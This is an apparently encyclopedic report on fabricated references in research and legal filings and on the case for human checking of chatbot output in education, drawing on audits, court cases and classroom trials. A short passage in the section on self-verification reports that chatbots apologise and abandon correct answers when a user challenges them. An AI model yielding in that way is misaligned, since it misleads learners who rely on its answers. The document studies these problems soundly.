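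Other audits count papers instead of references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report on an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI. The company's program ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only real references and 13 were unclear. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the year's seven million publications, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number may be higher, since nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand.

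*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit led by Topaz found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Rates are higher in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with false references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined four leading machine learning and security conferences and found likely false references even in award-winning papers.

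| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Untraceable titles above the earlier level | 0.27% of references |
| *Lancet* audit | Biomedical papers, 2026 | At least one fabricated reference | 1 in 277 papers, or 0.4% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least one work that did not seem to exist | About 1.6% of publications (derived) |
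| Sakai and colleagues | Three conferences, 2025 | At least one possibly false reference | 2.6% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two likely false references | About 5% of papers |

These shares are not directly comparable, because the audits also define false references differently. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference as false if it has a real title but largely wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues check only titles, so they would count the same reference as valid.

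False references also appear in research on education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked the literature on computing education and confirmed 30 false references in 14 papers. At the field's main American conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The authors started with 464 suspicious references and kept only those they could show were false, so 30 is a cautious count.

It is harder to tell how well editors and reviewers catch these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. But the head of Grounded AI told *Nature* that his program flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share. Both can be true, because Zhao and colleagues studied only papers that a journal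 eventually accepted. Editors may reject many of the worst papers but leave false references in the ones they accept.

Some editors now look for false references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them. Automated checks are cheap, at about four US cents a paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans, but a person still has to review what they flag.

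References can be wrong even when authors say they have checked them. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found a garbled reference to his own work in a dental journal paper. One of the paper's authors told *Nature* that they had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. The author called the garbled one a corrupted citation that had slipped in during drafting, and the journal corrected it.

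### Student papers and librarians' work

Much less is known about references in students' work, which nobody publishes or indexes. Alex Watson, a librarian at the University of Mississippi, studied AI-generated sources that students had submitted. *Hallucinated Citation Analysis* (Watson, 2025) reports that most of the false ones were "remixes of real authors, real titles, and real publications". The study's summary gives no counts, so it is evidence of what these references look like but not of how many students submit them.

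Naddaf and Quill examine a false reference that GPT-4o produced for a review of research on mental health. It named a psychologist who studies the subject and two real co-authors. The journal was real, the volume matched the year and the page numbers were plausible. The DOI began like others from that journal but led nowhere. Even a teacher who knew the field could easily think the paper was genuine.

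Librarians often have to check such references, and some academic librarians report that this now takes much more of their time. Watson has led a workshop for other librarians on what their role should be, NC LIVE's *AI-Hallucinated Citations in Libraries*. *HalluCheck* (Watson and Sota, 2025) presents a program that detects fabricated citations. Librarians also find false references in published work. A librarian at a hospital in Sheffield told Retraction Watch about an article in a Springer journal with "a preposterous number" of them. When asked to explain, the author supplied a second list with more nonexistent sources, and then a third with real ones.

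The search tools that librarians use are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar lists works that appear in other papers' references, even when it has no copy of them, so an invented paper can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Information Today suggests searching for the exact title but warns that this is not foolproof, particularly if the author took the reference from Google Scholar. Since models seldom invent the same reference twice, false references that recur probably spread mainly when people or search tools copy them from published papers.

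### A real source for an invented disease

A reference can also pass all of these checks and still be worthless. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it under false names in a blog post and two preprints.

The team made the papers easy to recognize as a hoax. The lead author was listed at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, neither of which exists. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and the listed funder was a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The name of the supposed eye condition was also wrong, since doctors use "-mania" only in psychiatry.

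Several chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini gave blue light as the cause. People made the same mistake. *Cureus*, the medical journal that had published the studies by Athaluri and Bhattacharyya, printed an article that cited one of the papers, then retracted the article in March 2026. After *Nature* described the experiment the following month, several chatbots began to correct their answers.

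A student who looked up the paper in 2025 would have found it, with the right title and authors, and it would have supported the chatbot's answer. That answer might not be a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition, because it matched a source. Only someone who read the paper with some attention or looked for other evidence of the disease would have found the error. The hoax does not show how often chatbots repeat false sources, and the hoaxers had an advantage because no genuine research on bixonimania existed to contradict them.

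### Court filings

False references have caused the most public trouble for lawyers, because an opponent has a reason to look them up and a judge can punish the person who filed them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by the decisions even after the other side could not find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of them $5,000. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

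Judges generally allow lawyers to use AI but hold them responsible for every citation. A 2026 change to one American state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Both checks were needed in Georgia, where a prosecutor drafted an order with at least five invented cases and five real ones that did not support the point. The state's supreme court suspended her from appearing before it for six months. In California, a judge fined a law firm's managing partner for failing to supervise a junior lawyer whose filing contained a false citation.

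Using a specialist legal tool does not remove this duty. According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 study found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Most involve people who represent themselves. In the same month a separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

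None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It omits false citations that lawyers remove before filing and those that nobody notices. The total can also rise while models improve. Suppose people file 100,000 documents written with AI, 1% contain a false citation, and courts discuss a tenth of those in their decisions, which makes 100 cases. If AI use then grows tenfold and the error rate halves, there will be 500 cases.

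eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since people would then have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a weak argument, because courts seldom return to old filings to check their citations. Judges and opposing lawyers may well be looking harder than they used to, and the database cannot separate that from a real increase.

It can also be impossible to tell whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer who wrote it denied using generative AI for that part and could not explain where the cases came from. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE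 CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI failures included the case anyway and listed generative AI as the system responsible.

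## Why human checking is said to be necessary in education

Many researchers, teachers' bodies and governments argue that people must check what language models produce in schools and universities against independent evidence before anyone relies on it. They argue this because a student who works alone with a chatbot usually has nobody else with a reason to check its claims. In court, if a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side has a reason to look for it.

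### Who makes the argument

Peltekova, Miteva and Patias (2026), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Educational Tools*, call false statements "pedagogical liabilities" and propose three layers of protection: clearer prompts, models that draw on trusted material, and checks on the output. As part of the output checks, teachers approve, edit or reject material before students see it. Peltekova et al. think this human review matters most when the stakes are high or students are still forming their understanding.

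Doucet (2026), a Canadian school vice-principal, makes a longer version of the case in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, published by Education International, a federation of teachers' unions with over 33 million members. Doucet borrows the phrase "the Novice's Dilemma" from the education professor Punya Mishra to describe how the people who most need a chatbot's help are often the least able to tell when the help is wrong. Doucet adds that people normally take fluency and warmth as signs that a speaker is trustworthy, but a chatbot's reply can have both without expertise or accountability behind it.

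England's Department for Education says in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* that AI output "requires professional judgement to check for appropriateness and accuracy". UNESCO's 2023 guidance, as summarized in MDIA's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, is for institutions to validate AI systems before using them, which is a check on the tool rather than on each answer. Lund University in Sweden tells its teaching staff in *Getting things wrong* that it does not yet expect students to have the expertise to spot random untruths, so staff need to help them find ways to check.

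Few of these writers set out every step, but the argument needs five premises:

1. Models still make false statements with confidence.
2. Learners often lack the knowledge to notice.
3. Errors that nobody corrects harm learning.
4. A model cannot vouch for its own output.
5. A teacher or institution remains answerable for teaching and grades.

"Necessary" can mean three things here. Checking may be necessary for accuracy, because false statements would otherwise reach students; for learning, because students would otherwise learn less; or for responsibility, because someone has to answer for the result. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the others, since a student can learn something from a wrong answer and a school is answerable even for a correct grade.

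### Error rates in tutoring, feedback and marking

The lowest published error rate comes from a trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors supervised it and edited the drafts. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another contained the Chinese word for "triangle", which is arguably not a factual error. At that rate, thirty pupils who each received fifty messages would see about two errors in total. The figure leaves out any errors the tutors missed.

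A tutor also has to judge the student's own work, and *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up themselves, names two ways this can go wrong. In a "missed error", the chatbot accepts a wrong answer, for example by responding to "7 × 8 = 54" with "Exactly right, well done". In a "false error", it marks correct work as wrong, for example by rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer.

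Current models can be poor at finding children's mistakes. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Google's Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. The researchers coded 1,170 cases from classrooms. In 555 of these there was a real mistake, and Gemini missed 371 of them, or two-thirds. It also diagnosed a mistake that wasn't there in 4.1% of all cases. In an earlier pilot it had missed only eight out of 45, so a small trial can make a tutoring program look better than it is.

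The two results differ so much partly because they measure different things. The LearnLM audit counted false statements among all messages, while the Scratch study counted the student errors that the model missed. Some of those misses were also false statements. For example, Gemini told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

Results on physics questions fell in between. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 46 questions from two standard tests of basic concepts, repeating each question 100 times. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. The errors were concentrated in certain questions. The model answered 11 of the 20 mechanics questions correctly every time and three incorrectly every time. It had to read each question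 from a screenshot and reply with a single letter, which probably made it less accurate than in an ordinary chat.

Error rates have clearly fallen on some tasks, which supports the objection that checking is becoming unnecessary. In research from 2024 described by The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT's methods and answers in algebra and statistics were wrong about a third of the time. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, tested ten models released between May 2024 and February 2026 on exercises for beginners. All ten were close to perfect in Python programming. On the medium and hard questions in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, the older models made many errors and the newer ones made far fewer. The objection is therefore strong for standard exercises but weaker for judging what a particular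 child has just done, a task on which Gemini did badly in the most recent of these studies.

There is less evidence on marking. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams and found some errors that a student would quickly spot, such as a correction to someone who had entered €0.30 instead of 30 cents. Others were convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) reports that in secondary schools that tried automated grading, many students questioned their scores, especially when a low grade came with positive comments. These complaints are a good reason for a teacher to recheck the scores, but they do not show how often the scores were wrong.

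Teachers and textbooks make mistakes too, so an error rate above zero alone doesn't justify treating AI differently. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students described five mistakes by tutors they took to be human and five by tutors they took to be AI. Ten incidents are too few to show that the two are equally reliable. The education newsletter No More Marking counters that textbooks and older tutoring software have error rates at or near zero, but offers this as opinion, not measurement.

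A stronger argument for human checking is that a chatbot writes a new text for each student, so nobody else has read it first. According to a Euronews opinion article (2023), a new textbook in most countries has to go through far more steps than a generative AI tool before it reaches a classroom. A publisher can check a textbook once for all its readers, and a reader who finds an error can report it. A teacher who makes a mistake does so in front of a class, where any pupil may object. Even if chatbots and textbooks had the same error rate, a chatbot's errors would be less likely to be noticed.

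### Whether learners notice

In the most direct test, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. Their paper, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, says that learners had reading materials and internet access so that they could check the chatbot's answers. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from the institute where Li works, gives the details. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

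Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no beliefs to compare the answer with. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Those who had used chatbots less, or whose first language was not English, reported fewer. Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the 15% reporting rate is probably a little lower than the rate at which they noticed errors.

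*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a test of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students solved eight mathematical puzzles meant for children about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and half of the recommendations were wrong. The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and 34 of the 36 accepted at least one.

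Their results also show that students who suspected an error often could not correct it. After rejecting a wrong recommendation, students chose from the four remaining answers and found the right one in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These students avoided a false belief but still needed a person or another source to give them the correct answer.

Before the puzzles, about half the students read a short text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These students accepted slightly fewer wrong recommendations than the rest (49% against 56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more of the correct ones (37% against 19%). The experiment had too few students to rule out that the text helped them spot errors, but it suggests that a general warning may make people more suspicious without improving their judgment.

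Some students do much better. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's physics solutions, two of them wrong. The students caught the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), but also rejected correct ones in 16 of 76. Deutsch and Oca's conclusion that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinated solutions therefore seems too pessimistic. But the conditions were favourable, because the students had taken or were taking courses in the subject, the questions covered basic ideas, and the survey asked directly whether each solution was correct. Performance was worse among students who used AI more often.

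Students who are told to look for errors do not always find them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students of power engineering had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, reached the same wrong answer and did not know how to proceed.

| Experiment | Learners and subject | What they had to do | Errors caught |
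|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 adults and college students, introductory statistics | Study, and report any problem for a bonus | About 15% |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students, maths puzzles | Decide whether to use the recommendation | 48% |
| *VArsity* | 30 engineering students, power systems | Find the errors in a solution | 56% (derived) |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students, basic physics | Judge whether each solution was correct | 92% |

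The tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but learners did worst when they were new to the subject and busy learning it, which is also when a chatbot tutor would be most useful.

The study by Yi and colleagues supports this within a single course. They randomly gave some of 318 university students access to GPT-4o during a session on Python or game theory, then tested everyone without it. When GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in game theory, students corrected it most often on the easy questions and much less often on the medium and hard ones. Even on the easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later. On the hard ones, students hardly ever found the correction themselves. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem first, question GPT-4o's answer or correct it.

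*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. Students more often answered wrongly by ignoring a correct suggestion than by following an incorrect one, which the study takes as a sign that they did not rely on AI too much. This does not follow, because the comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. Even very trusting students will seldom follow bad advice if the chatbot seldom gives it.

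Experts also make mistakes when an AI system gives them wrong information, though fewer than other people do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI system misjudged 66% of the questions, compared with about 76% for people without the training.

### Whether errors harm learning or help it

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who encountered the planted errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. The gap was larger for women and for people who knew less about statistics at the start. Participants solved these problems during the session, so the results provide little evidence of what they would remember a month later.

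In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 252 learners into four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none. The group with accurate feedback and the group with feedback that was always wrong both improved more than the group with none.

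Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners thought harder about the problems because they realized the feedback was unreliable. They spent more time on the task and were more confused than the learners without feedback. The tests before and after used the same questions, so memory may explain part of the improvement, but the group without feedback had the same advantage.

The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a clear gain. This is the most important result for schools, because a real chatbot mixes errors with correct answers. A learner who sees only nonsense soon stops trusting it, but one who sees a mixture has to judge every reply. A study of this size could miss a modest benefit, so the result does not prove that mixed feedback is useless. It does fit the findings of Li and colleagues if the harm comes from errors that nobody notices.

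*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* also distinguishes errors that students notice from errors they miss. A student who confidently spots an error may spend more time on the question and understand it better, but a convincing wrong explanation "silently" introduces a false idea.

Some teachers therefore use errors on purpose. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends giving students output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, and correct for the wrong reason, along with independent ways to check it, such as running tests or reading documentation. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children configured their own chatbots. If a child's instructions were unclear, a program rewrote the chatbot's replies to be wrong but still fluent, and stopped once the instructions improved.

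In lessons like these, someone knows where the errors are and can make sure students find them. This is a reason for teachers to choose errors carefully, but not a reason to leave students alone with random ones. Yi and colleagues did find that students who corrected GPT-4o's errors scored well in the later exam, but those students may have been stronger to begin with.

### Whether a model can vouch for itself

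Ross, in *Using Generative AI with Healthy Skepticism*, tells students at the University of Virginia that AI generally does not detect its own errors, so the user has to verify the answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes an exchange in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. It apologized and gave the correct figure only because the student already had the right number and asked whether the mean wasn't 12.167.

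A chatbot's apology doesn't show that its new answer is right. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) warns that such apologies create an illusion of learning and correction, and that models also abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Suppose the student writing about school start times asks the chatbot, "Are you sure marks didn't go up?" If the chatbot changes its answer, the change may be due to the question rather than to anything in the study.

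Ross's claim is too strong if taken literally, because models have internal signals of uncertainty and widely varying answers are a sign of guessing. But these signals miss some errors completely. On two of the mechanics questions that Deutsch and Oca used, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts, so asking it again would only have made a student more confident in the wrong answer.

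All of this shows that the check must come from outside the model, but not that a person has to do it. Yi and colleagues' teaching platform ran students' Python code against test cases, which is faster and more reliable than having a teacher read it. Simple software can also find dead links and recalculate an average. Peltekova and colleagues include automated fact-checking in the same layer of protection as human review. People are hardest to replace where a program has no reference answer to use, such as when judging whether an essay fairly represents the studies it cites.

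Making a chatbot sound less sure is a partial remedy at best. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A learner who sees a warning on every answer still doesn't know which ones to check. Shorter replies helped people notice errors of logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

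### Who answers for the result

The English policy makes the person who produced a document, and their organization, professionally responsible for its content, whatever tools they used. Doucet fears an "accountability vacuum" where no person makes the decision. He gives the example of 2020, when the pandemic had closed British exam halls and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had given, and students from poorer backgrounds were twice as likely to lose out. He writes that responsibility for the harm remained diffuse.

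The Ofqual case, which involved no language model and no hallucinations, shows that a person needs to be responsible for grades even when software makes no false statements. A student with a disappointing grade is entitled to an explanation and a chance to appeal, even if the grade is right. One teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compares AI grading software to a new teaching assistant: "I still review and make final grading decisions".

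This premise is a claim about what schools owe their students, so lower error rates can't refute it. But it supports less checking than people often suppose. A head teacher is answerable for the school's textbooks but doesn't have to read every page, and can rely on the publisher's checks, look at samples and act on complaints. UNESCO's call to validate AI systems before use fits this model. The person responsible for a result must be able to explain and change it, and must have good grounds for relying on the tool. This comes close to requiring a check of every final grade, but requires much less checking for practice quizzes.

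A person's name on AI output does not guarantee that anyone checked it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) reports growing evidence that teachers often pass on AI feedback with little or no change.

### Whether unchecked help is better than none

The comparison so far has been between checked and unchecked chatbots, but many students have neither a tutor nor a teacher with time to spare. Doucet cites a UNESCO projection that the world will be short of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030. A student in an overcrowded school, or at home at ten in the evening, may have to choose between an unchecked chatbot and no help at all.

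Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help learners. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a language model acted as a Socratic tutor, which helps learners work out the answer themselves. It improved their performance on new questions similar to those they had practised, increased their interest and reduced their frustration. Among the 99 people who had this tutor, those who corrected more of their own mistakes also did better, though this is only a correlation. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, accurate feedback also worked better than no feedback.

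Access to a language model does not guarantee that students learn more. In a study by Yi and colleagues, students who mostly copied GPT-4o's answers got higher marks on the assignment, but did no better on the exam than students who had never had access. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* reports a widely quoted OECD result that pass rates rose by nine percentage points when inexperienced tutors used AI support. A human tutor was present in every case, so the result supports combining AI with human tutoring but does not show that AI access is enough by itself.

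Copying would be a problem even if every answer were correct. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an "assistance dilemma", in which too little help leaves students stuck and too much replaces the thinking they need to do. It cites a programming course where students who used AI more often did worse on tests taken without it. This does not prove that the help harmed them, because struggling students may ask for more help. But fact-checking would not solve the dilemma, because a teacher or a well-designed program would still have to decide when to hold back an answer.

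The International Task Force on Teachers claims in *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) that AI cannot replace the social side of education, such as empathy and ethical reasoning. This may be true, and it is a reason to have teachers, but it doesn't explain why they should check chatbots' output.

The case for unchecked help is therefore good where no teacher is available and the tool makes students do the thinking, but it does not show that a school with teachers can do without checks.

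### Age, subject and stakes

Age matters partly because younger students know less. UNESCO's guidance proposes a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class, according to Media and Learning's *UNESCO urges swift regulation of generative AI in schools*. The director of an AI education centre in London says in *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), training material for school staff in England, that students often do not understand what hallucinations are and "don't necessarily know to check the information".

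But the participants in Li and colleagues' study were adults, and they missed most of the errors. An undergraduate in the first week of a statistics course may need as much protection as a fifteen-year-old. Li's suggestion, which would apply at any age, is that teachers keep chatbots out of students' first encounter with a concept and bring them in later, for example when students are revising for a test.

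How often a model errs and what can catch its errors depend on the subject. In beginners' Python, errors are rare and a program can find most of them. In game theory or physics, they have been more common, and a student needs a worked solution or a teacher to find them. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that teachers compare AI-written question papers with the prescribed textbook themselves. Some tasks, such as encouraging a student or writing to a parent, have no published standard to check against, so the teacher who knows the child should keep authority over them.

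How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on the stakes. Guidance in England limits AI marking to "low-stakes" work such as quizzes and homework, and still tells teachers to check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. A wrong quiz mark does little damage if the student can query it, whereas a wrong final grade can make someone lose a university place.

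| Situation | For accuracy | For learning | For responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner studies a new topic | Strong case, since beginners miss most errors | Strong case, since unnoticed errors do the most harm | The school should test the tool and watch how students use it |
| A student revises familiar material | Weaker case, since the student can catch many errors | Finding errors may help | The same |
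| A beginner writes code that a program can test | The program can do most of the checking | A teacher may need to see that the student did the thinking | The same |
| Software marks a practice quiz | A teacher can check samples | A wrong mark may mislead the student | Someone must be able to correct a mark |
| Software proposes a final grade | Strong case for checking each one | Little bearing, since the course is over | A person must make the decision |

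The table is a judgement based on limited evidence, especially for young children. Most experiments on noticing errors used adults or students close to adulthood, and each lasted a single session or task. Participants did not have months to learn where a particular chatbot tends to go wrong, or to become careless because it was usually right.

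## How human checking works in education and where it fails

Schools and universities check model output in four main ways. These differ in how much of the output a person reads, what that person compares it with, and whether they check it before a student sees it.

| Arrangement | What the person checks | Against what | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | Every reply that a model drafts for a pupil | The question, the right answer and the pupil's own words | A tutor | Before the pupil sees it |
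| Review of materials or marks | A lesson plan, a worksheet or a set of marks | The curriculum, the textbook, the mark scheme and the pupils' work | The class teacher | Before the lesson, or before marks go out |
| Inspection of a sample | Some of the output, ideally picked at random | The same evidence | School or course staff | Often after students have used it |
| Verification by the student | The claims that the student wants to use | Papers, books, data or the student's own working | The student | Before relying on the claim |

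Approving every message protects pupils most but requires a tutor in every conversation. Leaving verification to students requires very little of a school, but students usually know the least about the subject.

### A tutor approves every message

The British trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, is the best-documented example. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes seven weeks of maths lessons in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The pupils answered short sets of multiple-choice questions on Eedi, an online maths platform, and got help if they answered the first question of a set wrongly. For 91 randomly chosen pupils, the help was a hint written in advance for that wrong answer. The other 74 went into a live chat. In each chat, a human tutor was randomly assigned either to work alone or to supervise LearnLM.

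In a supervised chat, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM drafted a short reply meant to lead the pupil to the mistake. A tutor then approved, edited or replaced the draft before the platform sent it. The 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and their job was to revise each message until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

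The tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without changes. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts with edits of only one or two characters, nearly all of which removed or changed an emoji. Most of the 926 edits had little to do with facts. The most common reason was pacing (44.3%), because LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain themselves after they had found the answer. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated". Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

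The trial's figure of five factual errors, or 0.1% of drafts, is a minimum, because it comes from a later review in which tutors rechecked only the drafts they had edited or rewritten. Any false statement a tutor had approved without noticing would be among the other 2,691 drafts, which the review did not cover. Three of the five errors misstated the pupil's answer. In one, the pupil had chosen "Impossible" and LearnLM's draft gave the choice as "Certain". A tutor who read the draft without the pupil's answer would have missed the error.

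Pupils did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone:

| Result after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later answer in the set right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next set right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning because the next set covers a new topic. LearnLM leads human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. The team also warns that maths questions with a single right answer and known misconceptions suit a model unusually well, and that the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

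No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial cannot show how much the tutors' approval contributed. NSSA's *Research Notes*, from a tutoring research group at Stanford, concludes that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own", but this does not follow from the trial, because tutors changed a quarter of the messages before any pupil read them.

Later trials have the same gap. Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger one in April 2026. According to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil spends a school term in one of four groups: written content, a human tutor, or one of two versions of an AI tutor, one of which also receives the pupil's past results and misconceptions. The main measure is an independent standardized test, a clear improvement on the first trial. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial has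 1,525 pupils and a human tutor reviews every AI message. The trial will therefore compare supervised AI with human tutors and written content, but not with unsupervised AI. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared.

J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial in the 2026–27 school year with about 5,900 British students who use Eedi. Eedi plans an American trial that same year with at least 500 students, again under human supervision. Strong studies of this kind are rare. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence.

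Researchers could measure the value of approval without exposing any pupil to an unsupervised model. A second group of tutors could check a random sample of the approved drafts and count the errors that the first group let through.

### A teacher reviews materials or marks

A teacher reviewing a lesson plan has more time than a tutor in a live chat, and can check the plan against the curriculum and a textbook. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, tested this arrangement with Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy. Its October 2026 announcement, *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, reports on 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11. A randomly chosen group was encouraged to use Aila for ten weeks. The rest had to avoid it but could use other AI tools.

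Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the others. Independent teachers judged their resources to be no worse, according to the charity's summary of the trial. The figures cover total preparation time, so they presumably include the time teachers spent checking Aila's output. But teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and the independent teachers judged overall quality rather than counting false statements. The charity still advises teachers to check AI materials for accuracy.

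When a program marks a pupil's work, the teacher compares its score and comments with the work itself. *EduWild* describes two of the errors to look for, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. It also lists explanations pitched too high or too low for the pupil, which a check for false statements alone would miss. Some errors are obvious to anyone who has the question. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, the model's feedback on a statistics question about dog and cat owners brought in birds and fish. More often the feedback was incomplete for the purposes of the course, which only someone who knew the course would notice.

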